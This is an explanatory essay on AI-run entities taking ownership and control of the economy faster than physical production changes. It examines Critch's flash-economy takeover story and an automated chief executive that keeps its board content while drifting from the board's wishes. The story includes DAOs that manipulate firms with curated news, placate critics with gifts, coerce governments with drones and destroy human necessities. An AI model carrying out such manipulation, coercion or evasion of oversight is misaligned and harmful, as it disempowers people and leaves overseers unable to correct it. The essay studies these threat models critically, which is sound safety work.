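# Fast transfer of ownership and control to AI-run entities while physical production lags

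## Ownership, control and production, and why they change at different speeds

An economy consists of physical things, such as houses, mines and power stations, and rights over those things. The rights can change hands much faster than anyone can build or rebuild the things. An investor can buy a large stake in a steel company in one morning without changing how its furnaces run that afternoon. Writers on AI safety are interested in this difference in speed because, in some scenarios, AI-run entities gain ownership or control of much of the economy before people react. AI-run entities are companies, funds and other organisations in which AI systems make the decisions, whoever owns them.

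Could AI-run entities gain ownership and control of the economy while its physical output hardly changed, and would that disempower people? Disempowerment means the lasting loss of people's ability to decide what happens to them and to the resources they need. Most of the scenarios are multipolar, meaning they contain several powerful AI systems or groups, none of which dominates the rest. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the best-known fast version, in which a "flash economy" of AI-run entities forms within months. In slower versions, such entities accumulate a growing share of all wealth.

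Owning a great deal and having power over people don't always go together. A fund could own every apartment in a city without doing anything its tenants would notice, while a manager who owned none of them could evict every tenant.

### The rent, the decisions and the building

In a block of forty flats, the right to the rent is a financial claim, meaning a right to money or to part of an asset's income. Control rights include the power to decide who lives there, at what price, and whether the flats should become a hotel. Both are distinct from the physical building, with its pipes and lift.

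Suppose the owner sells the next ten years of rent to a pension fund for a lump sum. The claim to the income changes hands, but the same manager goes on repairing the same boiler. If the owner instead keeps the rent but signs a contract giving a management firm full say over leases and repairs, the firm makes the decisions while the owner still receives the income. If a fire guts the top floor, everyone keeps the same rights, but over fewer flats.

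Title, which is ownership that a legal system recognises and will enforce, normally brings the claim and the control right together, so people tend to think of ownership as one thing. But an owner can separate the two by contract, and large businesses often do. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes how bitcoin miners, companies that run warehouses of computers to earn bitcoin, have been leasing their sites to AI firms. One miner, Hut 8, leased out a campus in Louisiana for $7 billion over 15 years. The miners' specialised chips cannot run AI. In the simplest of these deals, the AI firm brings its own computers, and the miner supplies the building, cooling and electricity. The miner keeps the site and collects rent, while the tenant decides what the site computes.

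### Companies, smart contracts and DAOs

A block of forty flats is likely to belong to a limited company. The law treats a company as an owner in its own right, so it can hold title, sign contracts, borrow and go to court. "Limited" means that the people who put money in, the shareholders, can normally lose no more than they put in. A share usually combines a financial claim on any profits the company pays out with a control right in the form of a vote. Shareholders elect a small board of directors, which sets the company's direction and appoints its top managers, and the managers run the business from day to day. A shareholder with most of the votes can normally replace the board, but she cannot give orders directly to staff such as the block's caretaker.

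People can quickly gain control of assets that are slow to transfer by buying the company that owns them. If a company owns a building, whoever buys the company's shares gains control of the building, but the company keeps the title and the land registry entry doesn't change. The same is true of a company that owns ten thousand houses or a copper mine.

Some newer organisations replace part of this chain of people with software. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and update under common rules, so no single operator can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out a transfer automatically when its conditions are met. For example, it might hold a tenant's deposit and release it on a set date. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses smart contracts to manage its funds and votes. Its members typically vote with tokens, which are units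 recorded on the blockchain.

After a successful vote in a company, people still have to carry out the decision, but in a DAO the vote itself can release the money without a manager's approval. This works only for assets that exist on the blockchain. To own a block of flats, a DAO will usually need a company or person that the land registry accepts as the owner.

AI systems can already act at some of these points. According to Wu, a typical autonomous agent controls its own blockchain wallet and can swap tokens or lend money without a person approving each transaction, although most deployments have spending limits and a list of permitted actions.

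### Seconds, weeks and years

An exchange's computers match a buyer and a seller of shares in well under a second, but the transfer happens later. *Understanding Settlement Cycles*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, distinguishes the trade date, when the order is executed, from the settlement date, when the money and shares must arrive. Since May 2024, the American standard has been one business day between the two. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, announced the change, it gave the example of an investor who sells shares on Monday and gets the money on Tuesday.

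Technology explains only part of that interval. The first exchanges allowed 14 days, enough for a rider and a ship to deliver a certificate, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Upcoming Compliance Date*. The New York Stock Exchange had cut the wait to one day in the 1920s, while still using paper. The wait had grown to five days by 1968 and returned to one only in 2024. So the speed of transfer depends a good deal on how institutions choose to organise it, and they have slowed it before.

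Financial institutions are speeding up transfers of ownership. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) is the central record-keeper for American securities, and its parent, DTCC (2026), values the securities DTC holds at $114 trillion. On 15 July 2026, DTC processed the first real trades using tokens that represent those holdings, and a later DTCC release (2026) announced that the service had gone live in October. *Tokenisierung vor dem Durchbruch?*, from the German trade outlet BTC-ECHO, reports that 20 financial firms were taking part at launch and that 34 securities were eligible, with a combined market value of about $30 trillion. That figure covers everything eligible, not the amount converted. DTC aims to turn a holding into tokens within 15 minutes during business hours, after which the firms can transfer the tokens to each other at any time.

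On Ethereum, the blockchain where most AI agents' transactions take place, a new block of transactions can be added to the record every 12 seconds, an interval that eth2book.info's *Technical Overview* calls a slot. A block becomes final after about 15 minutes, according to ethereum.org's *Single slot finality*, and from then on nobody can alter or remove it without destroying at least a third of all the currency that participants have pledged as security. Developers would like to cut this wait to a single slot. In late November 2026, the next major upgrade had no date for the main network, and the headline features listed in The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) were unrelated to this change.

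Selling a house takes much longer, although nothing physical moves there either. In the United States, a buyer with a mortgage commonly waits a month or two for the keys after the seller accepts the offer. In England the wait is often several months. People spend that time checking things. The lender values the house, a surveyor looks for damp, and a lawyer confirms that the seller owns it. AI systems could plausibly do much of that checking in minutes, if lenders and registries accepted the results.

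Building takes longer still, and the time varies widely. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in under a year, in 2019, which is about as fast as anyone builds a large plant. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about a decade each. According to Wu, a grid connection alone now takes 3 to 5 years to obtain, and three years is nearly eight million Ethereum slots. Wu's figure comes from a survey of power plants waiting to connect at the end of 2023, so it may fit a new factory less well.

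Some of the delay in physical production is administrative. The wait for a grid connection, for example, includes studies, permits and negotiation with the grid operator, and a determined government could shorten that part. The rest is the time it takes to make turbines, pour foundations and train crews. Anyone describing a scenario in which AI-run entities transform the physical world within a year, rather than merely come to own it, has to explain how they get through both kinds of delay.

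Among bitcoin miners, contracts for AI capacity are running ahead of construction. By Wu's count from their annual filings, eleven listed miners had committed about 2,700 megawatts of working capacity to AI at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly two million homes. AI's share would roughly double if the count included capacity that the miners had promised in signed agreements but not yet switched on.

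### Who acts on a title

Legal title has effect only when people, courts or machines act on it. If the tenants of a building refuse to pay a new owner, the owner goes to court, the court makes an order, and eventually an officer changes the locks. If the officer doesn't enforce the order, the deed is worth very little. A building with electronic locks may not need an officer, because whoever controls the software can shut people out.

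The DTC tokens show how many layers can separate a holder from the underlying asset. Under the arrangement that SEC staff (2025) agreed not to challenge, one firm can send a token directly to another without instructing DTC, but the registered owner of the shares is always Cede & Co., a company that holds securities in its name on DTC's behalf. The tokens are another way of telling DTC what to write in its books. They are neither the shares nor the legal entitlements to them, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New SEC Guidance Provides Regulatory Pathway for DTC Securities Tokenization Services* (2026) points out. Only wallets that DTC has screened and registered can receive them. The system's designers combined fast transfer with central reversal (the undoing of a completed transfer). DTC can create, destroy or forcibly move a token to deal with errors, losses or wrongdoing, and must list each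 such intervention in a quarterly report to the regulator.

With an ordinary blockchain payment, by contrast, there is "no undo button", in Wu's words, once an agent has sent the money, and no DTC to ask for a reversal. But only the entry in the record is final. That gives the recipient of a coin the whole asset, because the coin exists only in the record. If the entry represents a flat, whoever holds the keys still controls the flat until a court enforces the record or the lock is updated to match it.

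The record in turn depends on people and equipment. The Block reports that on a call in November 2026, Ethereum's core developers kept a rule that sharply raises the price of storing new data, despite earlier worries about its effect on existing smart contracts. Smart contracts run automatically, but a group of people can change the terms on which they run. When Amazon's cloud service broke down in October 2025, Wu recounts, the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood went offline within minutes while the blockchains kept running. Customers' coins stayed where they were, but customers could not trade them on those platforms.

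Courts routinely enforce valid titles, and by default the legal system would do so for AI-run entities as it does for any other owner. A judge who hears an eviction case asks whether the landlord company owns the building and whether the tenant has paid, and has no reason to ask whether a person or a program decided to bring the case. As long as judges, clerks, police officers and engineers have to act before a title has any effect, they can refuse, and even an AI-run entity that owned half the country would depend on their cooperation. But stopping enforcement would take a deliberate decision by someone with the authority to make it, and that person would have to notice in time. People will also have fewer chances to refuse as machines, such as electronic locks, take over enforcement.

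### Four questions to ask of any transfer

Anyone who wants to know what a sudden change of ownership amounts to can ask:

1. What moved: a financial claim, a control right, title, or some combination?
2. How fast did it move?
3. Who could reverse it?
4. What physical change followed?

They apply equally to a fictional economy of DAOs, a stock market crash and the seizure of an oil company. Suppose, for example, a private company owns the forty flats, and its only shareholder sells every share to an AI-run fund on a Monday morning. The fund gets the claim on the profits and the right to appoint the board as soon as the sale is signed, while the company keeps title to the building. The fund can have a new board in place by that afternoon and a new manager by Tuesday. This would take longer with a listed company, since in the United States a public offer for its shares has to stay open for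 at least twenty business days. The leases still bind the company, so most tenants will notice nothing until renewal, some months later. To turn the building into a hotel, the fund would need permission, builders and probably a year or more.

The answer to the third question changes over time. In the first weeks, a court that found fraud in the sale could return the shares and leave everything as it was before. Once the builders have stripped out the flats and the tenants have moved elsewhere, the court can still return the shares, but the old owner would get back a half-built hotel instead of occupied flats.

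## Critch's flash economy story, step by step

A building can be bought much faster than it can be rebuilt, and Critch's flash economy story applies that gap to a whole economy. The story, titled "The Production Web, v.1d: DAOs", is the last of four versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Automated companies take years to push people aside in the first three versions, but most of the decisive events in this one happen in little more than a year.

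Critch doesn't offer the dates as a forecast, and he takes no position on how fast this could happen. He mainly claims that competition to produce more would lead an automated economy to the same end, whichever companies or AI systems carried out the steps. Still, the dates make the story easy to test, because a reader can ask what changed hands at each step and how long that would really take.

### Days 1 to 180: deals

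On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. The currency will gain value if people use it a lot, so CoinMart also gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build DAOs that search the web for companies that could profitably do business together, approach them by email, and take a cut of the profits through smart contracts. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

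If one of these DAOs introduces a sawmill to a furniture maker and takes 2% of what the two earn together, it gains only a financial claim. The sawmill's owner still decides what to cut, and she can leave when the contract ends.

The DAOs then make deals with human companies for computers on which to develop better bargaining software, which would earn them more GasCoin. These deals give them control rights over machines that already exist. By day 90, many DAOs can predict very reliably how human institutions will behave, including the stock market, and can infer private information by detective work. Some have also started AI research programmes.

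One DAO sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, such sites begin to publish true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. For example, a report that a retailer is short of cash might lead its managers to accept a partner they would have turned down a month earlier. These reports change how people use their rights without transferring any. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

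This is very fast, and Critch doesn't explain how the DAOs complete each negotiation so quickly when the other side is human. Large companies often take months to approve a new supplier, and their lawyers need time to read contracts. The date is more believable if the companies have automated their own purchasing or fear that competitors will sign first.

The first physical change comes just before the six-month mark. Several DAOs hire mining and construction companies to supply materials for large, well-defended facilities. Others hire manufacturers and robotics companies to build machines for running mines and factories, mostly to designs that the DAOs' research programmes produced between days 90 and 120. Construction starts within the first six months.

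At this point the DAOs don't need to own much. People still own and manage the companies that dig, pour concrete and assemble robots, and they could refuse the DAOs' orders. In the story they don't, partly because few of them realize how large a share of the economy now passes through DAO deals. Only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice this.

### Months 6 to 12: landlords and gifts

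One DAO that has done well in the stock market now buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. This is the story's only large purchase of ownership. The DAO gains a financial claim and control rights, while the companies keep title to their properties.

The DAO uses its new position to build free solar-powered homes and robotic farms. Ten carpenters working with robots can build a house in six hours. Critch points out that people have built one in three and a half hours without robots, so the speed is plausible for a single house. The scale is harder to believe, because the project hires about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, and completes 10,000 houses a day, roughly the previous worldwide rate of urban construction. As robots replace the carpenters, the rate reaches 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. If the rate rose steadily between those two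 figures, the DAO would finish about ten million houses in six months, and each would need a plot, a water supply and, in most places, a permit.

The free houses also delay opposition. Although they lower the price of existing homes, which would normally turn homeowners into determined opponents, many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or even new houses to keep them from demanding regulation. Other DAOs subsidise the project because it improves the public's view of DAOs. Almost everyone is reading news that DAOs have selected to show the new economy in a good light, and some religious leaders call it a miracle. Officials who worry about the new economy have little evidence of harm to cite, because the change appears to make everyone better off. It doesn't frighten people into acting together as a pandemic does.

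In one of the slower versions, Critch adds a legal obstacle. Competition authorities that apply the "consumer welfare standard" ask whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for instance by raising prices. Such harm is hard to show when a company sells very cheaply or gives things away.

Critch may underrate the opposition, though. Cheap housing would also hurt mortgage lenders. If a bank has lent $300,000 against a house now worth $150,000, the house no longer covers the loan, and giving the homeowner a free yacht doesn't change that. Banks would therefore have a reason to object early, and they have influence because they are well organised and talk to regulators constantly, so the gifts would probably have to reach them too.

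### Year two: drones and factories

Year two opens with a news report that every nuclear-armed country has agreed to disarm, in a deal that a DAO negotiated with their leaders. Armed autonomous drones visited some of those leaders to encourage them. The deal transfers control over governments' most powerful weapons, and physical force helped to obtain it.

Three DAOs, including the one that builds houses, then begin to cover the Earth's surface with factories that mine materials and build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until it runs out of local resources. If every factory kept working, their number would grow sixfold each day, and one factory would become about 360 million in eleven days, more than two for every square kilometre of land. Critch spreads these events over months, so material shortages would presumably slow the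 growth a good deal.

To avoid a war among themselves, the three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into three conical sectors. They do this without buying the land or getting legal recognition, and each relies on fortifications to hold its sector. By the time people agree that the DAOs' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop, and people depend on them for basic needs. Eventually the DAOs deplete or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

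Every step in the story that coerces or kills people is physical. A family could rent a flat from a computer program for decades, but they would survive only days without water. The contracts and shares matter because they fund the defended facilities and keep people content while those facilities are being built.

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who compared seven stories of AI takeover in 2021, read this one in much the same way. In the fastest of the seven, a single AI system becomes far more capable than everyone else and takes over almost as soon as it is running. They thought Critch's DAOs, by contrast, could take over only after building their own infrastructure. Clarke and Martin also thought that people might be able to correct the DAOs' goals fairly easily if they had time to coordinate, but that events would move too fast for them to do so.

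Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), in which companies run by algorithms trade with each other until hardly any of their activity serves people. Alexander imagined a steel company and a maker of mining robots that buy only from each other. He still expected people to remain the ultimate shareholders of such an economy, barring an accident.

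### The same story with building ten times slower

Suppose every deal, report and share purchase happens on Critch's date, but all physical work takes ten times as long. Critch gives no completion date for the defended facilities. If building them takes six months in his version, from month 6 to month 12, it now takes five years.

| Step | What changes | Critch's date | With slower building |
|---|---|---|---|
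| Dozens of DAOs take a cut of deals | Financial claims | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Deals with almost every major company | Financial claims | Day 150 | Day 150 |
| DAO buys control of real estate companies | Financial claims and control rights | Months 6 to 12 | Months 6 to 12 |
| Free houses reach their highest daily rate | Physical assets | 100,000 a day in month 12 | 10,000 a day in year six |
| Defended facilities are ready | Physical assets | About month 12 | Year six |
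| Nuclear states disarm under threat from drones | Control rights, taken partly by force | Start of year two | Year six, if the DAOs must build the drones |
| Factories build more factories | Physical assets | Year two | Year six or later |

The financial and contractual steps all still happen when physical production lags. After a year, the DAOs have a cut of business across the economy and control many large landlords, but they have little to defend themselves with. Governments still have their armies and nuclear weapons. The free housing project has finished roughly a quarter of a million homes instead of ten million, which leaves far fewer people with a personal reason to be grateful. The DAOs could use money to make up some of that difference, since cash gifts and friendly news reports don't depend on construction.

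Critch's DAOs order new mines and new machines, but a patient and wealthy DAO might instead buy an existing mining company with its mines, or a drone manufacturer with a full warehouse. Slower construction would not delay such a purchase. But workers at the mines and warehouses can refuse orders, and governments license arms sales. Control of those companies would be worth most to a DAO that could replace the workers, which would still require robots.

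Slower construction delays the first self-multiplying factory by years, but adds little delay once that factory works. At a tenth of Critch's speed, each factory takes 60 hours to assemble, and the eleven rounds of growth take 110 days instead of eleven. Sixty hours is still extremely fast by present standards. Tesla's Shanghai plant was built very quickly, yet it took more than a thousand times as long as Critch's six hours. At that pace, eleven rounds would take about thirty years. So the danger in the last part of the story depends on whether robots can copy whole factories in days, which wealth alone does not determine.

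The extra years give people time to coordinate, which Clarke and Martin think the fast story lacks. But people might not use that time, as Critch's slower versions illustrate. In one, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. Eventually, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. These are stories, so they aren't evidence that governments would fail, but competition between countries could well waste a five-year delay. The DAOs' early wealth would also make that more likely, because landlords with controlling shareholders can lobby as well as build.

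### A real purchase: Twitter in 2022

The purchase of controlling shares is the easiest part of the story to check against experience, because people buy listed companies all the time. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, seven and a half months passed between his first large stake and the day he took control, even though he was one of the richest people in the world and was at first in a hurry.

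Musk passed 5% of Twitter's shares on 14 March 2022 and disclosed his stake on 4 April, according to Tulane Today's *Sources* (2022). Buyers at the time had ten days to disclose a stake of that size, so he was eleven days late, and he already held 9.2% when he filed. The SEC (2025) later alleged that he bought more than $500 million of shares after the deadline and underpaid by at least $150 million because the sellers didn't know he was building a stake. The price rose more than 27% on the day he disclosed it, according to the complaint, as quoted in The Nightly's *SEC sues Elon Musk, alleging failure to properly disclose Twitter ownership*.

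A DAO that wanted to buy shares quietly would also benefit from not disclosing its purchases, but it would have less time. *SEC Sues Elon Musk Over Twitter Stock Disclosures* mentions a 2023 amendment that cut the disclosure deadline from ten days to five business days. The DAO would also have to tell the SEC who controlled it, a difficult question for an organisation run by its own software.

On 14 April Musk offered $54.20 a share for all of Twitter. The next day its board adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive to buy control without the board's consent. If anyone acquired 15% of the shares without approval, the other shareholders could buy new shares at half price (Frier 2022, *Twitter adopts ‘poison pill’ defense to ward off hostile bid*).

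Suppose an unwelcome buyer holds 15 of a company's 100 shares, and the plan lets every other shareholder buy two new shares for each one she holds. If they all do so, the other 85 shares become 255, and the buyer's stake falls from 15% to under 6% (15 of 270 shares). Twitter's plan, which *Poison Pills* (2022) describes as very traditional, also gave the board ten business days for a "last look" after a buyer crossed the ownership threshold. Frier cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the board adopted the plan to gain time. The board could still accept an offer later.

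It did so on 25 April, eleven days after the offer. The agreement valued Twitter at about $44 billion and still needed approval from shareholders and from authorities in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan (Reorg, 2022). The American competition agencies had 30 days for their first review, and neither asked for more information, according to Fox Business' *Musk's Twitter acquisition clears U.S. antitrust review*. A staff email from Twitter (2022) gave the date of the shareholder meeting as 13 September, 141 days after the signing, and the shareholders approved the sale.

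By then Musk was trying to get out of the deal. Share prices had fallen, including Tesla's, and in July he told Twitter he wanted to end the deal, mainly because of a dispute over fake accounts. Twitter sued him in Delaware. In early October, two weeks before the trial, he agreed to go ahead at the original price, and the judge gave both sides until 28 October to finish. The court helped push a reluctant buyer into taking control of a company, and someone who had second thoughts about selling to an AI-run entity could expect similar legal pressure to complete the sale.

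### After the closing

The sale closed on 27 October. According to a filing by Twitter (2022), all nine directors left the board that day, Musk became the sole director, and new bylaws took effect with the merger. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in the shares before it opened the next morning. O'Brien and Ortutay (2022) report in *Elon Musk fires Twitter’s board and names himself sole director* that Musk had also fired the chief executive and other senior managers by the end of the week. Eight days into his ownership, about half of the 7,500 employees had lost their jobs, according to Capelouto (2022) in *Elon Musk has laid off entire teams at Twitter, employees say*. On 23 November the company stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 misinformation, and Semafor also lists the return of several banned accounts, including Donald Trump's.

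Few owners can change a business as quickly as Twitter's new owner could, because Twitter's product was software and the rules for using it, which staff could alter on the owner's orders. A DAO that bought a property rental company could dismiss the managers just as fast, but changing the buildings would take longer.

Reversing the purchase would have been difficult. The SEC's complaint asked for money and an order against future violations, but not for the return of the shares. Senator Chris Murphy posed a more direct threat when he asked for a national security review because a Saudi prince and his company had kept shares worth $1.89 billion and become the second-largest owner. The committee that conducts such reviews examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can order a foreign buyer to sell even after a deal has closed. A DAO with anonymous members in many countries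 might well attract the committee's attention.

### Which delays could faster bargaining remove?

Negotiation took up little of the time. Musk and Twitter's board reached agreement in eleven days, so the sale would have closed only slightly sooner if AI systems had negotiated it in eleven minutes. AI systems could save more time by drafting the documents, arranging the loans and answering regulators' questions. They might also avoid the delay caused by a buyer changing his mind. Musk's attempt to back out overlapped with the wait for the shareholder vote, but the sale didn't close until six weeks after the vote, so a willing buyer could probably have finished sooner.

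Legal waiting periods limit how fast a company can be bought. Delaware requires a company to give its shareholders at least 20 days' notice of a vote on a merger. Competition agencies can end their reviews early, but a buyer can't make them do so, and foreign authorities set their own timetables. A buyer can often avoid the vote by making a public offer for the shares, which must stay open for at least 20 business days. If the board is friendly and no agency objects, the whole purchase could take about a month.

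Critch's DAO has six months and could make many offers at once, so American law would allow this part of the story to happen roughly on schedule, but only if many people consented. Many large American landlords are real estate investment trusts, which pay little or no corporate tax if they meet certain conditions. One condition limits how concentrated their ownership can be, so their own rules commonly stop any shareholder from holding more than about 10% without the board's permission. The DAO would have to get permission from each board, either by paying well or by using the kind of leverage that its news sites provide.

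The DAO would also need a great deal of cash. When control of Twitter changed, the company had to offer to buy back two sets of its bonds at 101% of their face value. Landlords tend to carry heavy debts, some with similar buyback terms, so a DAO that bought ten landlords in one season might have to refinance much of their debt. Its bankers would then know about the purchases before most of the public, and they could refuse to lend.

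## Shareholders who keep their shares but stop making the decisions

A company's board could hand control to an AI system in one afternoon, free of charge, by telling the system to stop asking for approval. The shareholders would keep all their shares. By comparison, Elon Musk needed seven and a half months and tens of billions of dollars to take control of Twitter.

Critch describes this route in the slower stories of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the first, companies adopt software that manages their staff and eventually replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that hold back fall behind. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all human workers at most leading companies. The directors keep their seats, but they can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.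 Auditors can't help much, because the companies pay each other in digital currencies that leave no useful paper trail.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, asked in the comments why the shareholders would do so badly. A steel company whose automated chief executive was aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it tried to do what they wanted, would trade with other automated companies, make steel as cheaply as it could and reinvest most of the profits. None of that would harm the shareholders, who would own a growing company and could take money out later. Christiano also argued that owners who saved slightly less than their rivals would fall behind only very slowly. He asked where the company would use its resources against the shareholders' interests, why it would stop being able to pay them, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation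 to the directors if they were worried.

### How a board stops checking

Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader, answered by describing how company directors could come to hand over decisions. At first they meet the automated chief executive regularly, and their corrections keep it close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down and rivals are dropping theirs, so the directors tell the chief executive to act alone more often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors.

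The steel company's chief executive might begin by bringing every contract above $10 million to the board's Tuesday meeting. Then a competitor starts signing such contracts within the hour. The board responds by raising the threshold to $100 million and later to $1 billion, and eventually it meets only once a quarter to hear that profits are up.

The board has in practice given away a control right that it still legally holds. It could take the decisions back at its next meeting, but the directors gradually lose the knowledge they would need to make them. Outsiders might not notice, because although a listed American company must report its chief executive's departure within four business days, no specific rule requires it to announce that the directors have stopped reviewing the chief executive's decisions.

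### A game with two steel companies

Suppose two steel companies each earn $10 million a year for their shareholders while both boards keep their check-ins. A company that delegates takes $5 million of business from a rival that doesn't. Delegating also costs a company's shareholders $3 million through decisions they would have rejected. The table gives company A's earnings first, in millions of dollars.

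| | B keeps check-ins | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps check-ins | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A delegates | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A earns 12 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If B delegates, A earns 7 by delegating and 5 by not delegating. Each board does better by delegating whatever the other does, so both companies earn 7 when both could have earned 10. With these rules, both boards delegate whenever the business at stake is worth more than the cost of the unwanted decisions, and each company loses exactly that cost.

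The business at stake may be small. One reviewer of Critch's post pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time before anyone punishes them.

The game also explains modest losses much better than fatal ones. If delegating cost $8 million rather than $3 million, a company that delegated alone would earn $7 million, compared with $10 million if it didn't delegate. If its rival had already delegated, it would earn $2 million by delegating and $5 million by not doing so. A board that knew this would not delegate, whatever the other company did. So competition can push boards into a disaster only if they underestimate the cost, or if most of the cost falls on someone else.

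The second possibility supports Critch's argument better. Suppose there are a thousand such companies, and each one that delegates also does $10,000 of damage to every company, perhaps by polluting a river they all use. Each board would still gain by delegating, because the damage its own company does reduces that company's profits by only $10,000. But once all thousand have delegated, each suffers $10 million of damage on top of its $3 million cost, which turns a $10 million profit into a $3 million loss. This could happen even if every chief executive did its best for its own shareholders.

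Two boards whose companies compete year after year could avoid this outcome if each keeps its check-ins for as long as the other does. A board that dropped them first would gain $2 million once and then lose $3 million in every later year, so it would keep them if it cared about next year's money at least 40% as much as this year's. This works only if each board can see whether the other still holds check-ins, which is far harder to observe than a rival's prices.

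An investor with equal stakes in both companies does best when neither delegates, so some shareholders would want both to hold back. Large index funds own shares in most big listed companies and might therefore press both boards to keep their meetings, but they would run a legal risk. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the fund managers had used their stakes in coal companies to reduce coal supply. A coordinated slowdown in steel could bring a similar suit.

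### Whether this is ordinary misalignment

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, thought things go wrong in the stories because the AI systems don't pursue the goals of their own users and owners. She saw no need for a special explanation involving many companies. She accepted that AI systems loyal to different people could still harm each other, much as herders ruin a shared pasture. But she thought it plausible that solving alignment would also solve most of the cooperation problem, because people could ask their loyal AI systems to find better ways to cooperate.

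Christiano took the same view of the automated chief executive. He wrote that if it keeps the directors happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want, it is a textbook case of misalignment. Someone who asks a friend to look after her house for a year doesn't need to phone every morning to make sure he hasn't sold it, and if she did, the problem would be that she couldn't trust him.

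Critch regards alignment as a matter of degree. He would call this chief executive highly but imperfectly aligned, and he thinks small imperfections add up. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, a company that makes 10,000 decisions has about a 63% chance of at least one such failure. Over a million decisions, which an automated company might make quickly, failure is practically certain. But this arithmetic matters most when nobody can repair the mistakes, and a steel company can survive many overpriced contracts. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he objected that the systems in the story know of actions that would be much better for their owners and don't take them, which is a large failure.

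Another commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. In the commenter's view, companies aim to raise their share price, which they can do while poisoning their own shareholders or ruining another company in which those shareholders own shares. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico is an example of this conflict. UNSW's *Little Value in Bankrupt Ideology of Share Price* (2011) points out that BP's pursuit of shareholder value was disastrous for investors who also worked in the Gulf's fishing industry or owned shares in other oil companies that had to suspend operations there.

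This supports Critch's argument more than his own arithmetic does. A board could sincerely instruct its chief executive to maximise the share price, see excellent results and still be hurting the people it represents. Christiano would also call that misalignment, but the mistake would be in the board's instructions, so a more obedient machine would only carry out the mistake more effectively.

Christiano thought the story was possible. He expected many companies to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that pleased the board and passed the best available audits, so he doubted that commercial pressure alone would make AI safe. The two men mostly disagreed about which problem more researchers should work on. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the story required failures of both alignment and coordination. If people became much better at either,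 he wrote, it would no longer be very plausible.

### What the shareholders could still do

Shareholders who grew worried could try to dismiss the chief executive, sell their shares, sue the directors or dissolve the company.

A board can dismiss a chief executive on the day it decides to. If the board refuses, the shareholders first have to replace the board. In Britain, holders of 5% of the votes can demand a meeting to do this, and it must take place within about seven weeks. In the United States, shareholders often have to wait for the annual meeting. The investment firm Engine No. 1 launched a campaign against Exxon Mobil's board in December 2020 and won three of its twelve seats about six months later, with a stake of about 0.02%. It had to persuade the big funds, which had years of published accounts to judge by. Shareholders of an automated company would have to make their case from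 accounts that the AI chief executive had prepared. They would also need a replacement for it. When a human chief executive leaves, the staff still know how to run the mills, but in Critch's story the staff have retired.

Selling shares takes seconds, plus a business day for settlement, and the seller doesn't have to prove anything. She gets her money out, but the chief executive carries on as before with a different shareholder. Heavy selling would lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise new money, but that matters less if the company pays for its growth out of profits. Selling also doesn't protect a shareholder from polluted air.

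A lawsuit needs the most information and usually takes the most time. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, shareholders who accuse directors of neglecting their oversight have to show bad faith, for example that the directors never tried to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. Directors who had abandoned their check-ins would be at some legal risk, but they would probably be safer if they read a positive weekly summary from the chief executive, even if they learned nothing from it. Since Delaware changed its law in March 2025, shareholders' right to inspect company records has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes, which contain little if the board rarely questions its chief executive. A case can also take years. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over Elon Musk's pay in 2018. A judge cancelled the pay package in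 January 2024, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025.

Dissolving the company requires the least understanding of what the chief executive has been doing, because the shareholders only have to decide to stop it. In Delaware the board normally proposes the dissolution, and holders of a majority of the shares approve it. The company then has three years to settle its affairs, and someone has to run it in the meantime. The shareholders would also give up a profitable business, and the rival steel company would take its customers.

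All of these remedies work on one company at a time. They help with Christiano's problem, a chief executive that betrays its own shareholders, if the shareholders find out early enough. They do little about Critch's problem, because a board that brings back its Tuesday meetings makes its company the slow one in the table again, earning 5 while its rival earns 12.

### How much companies delegate now

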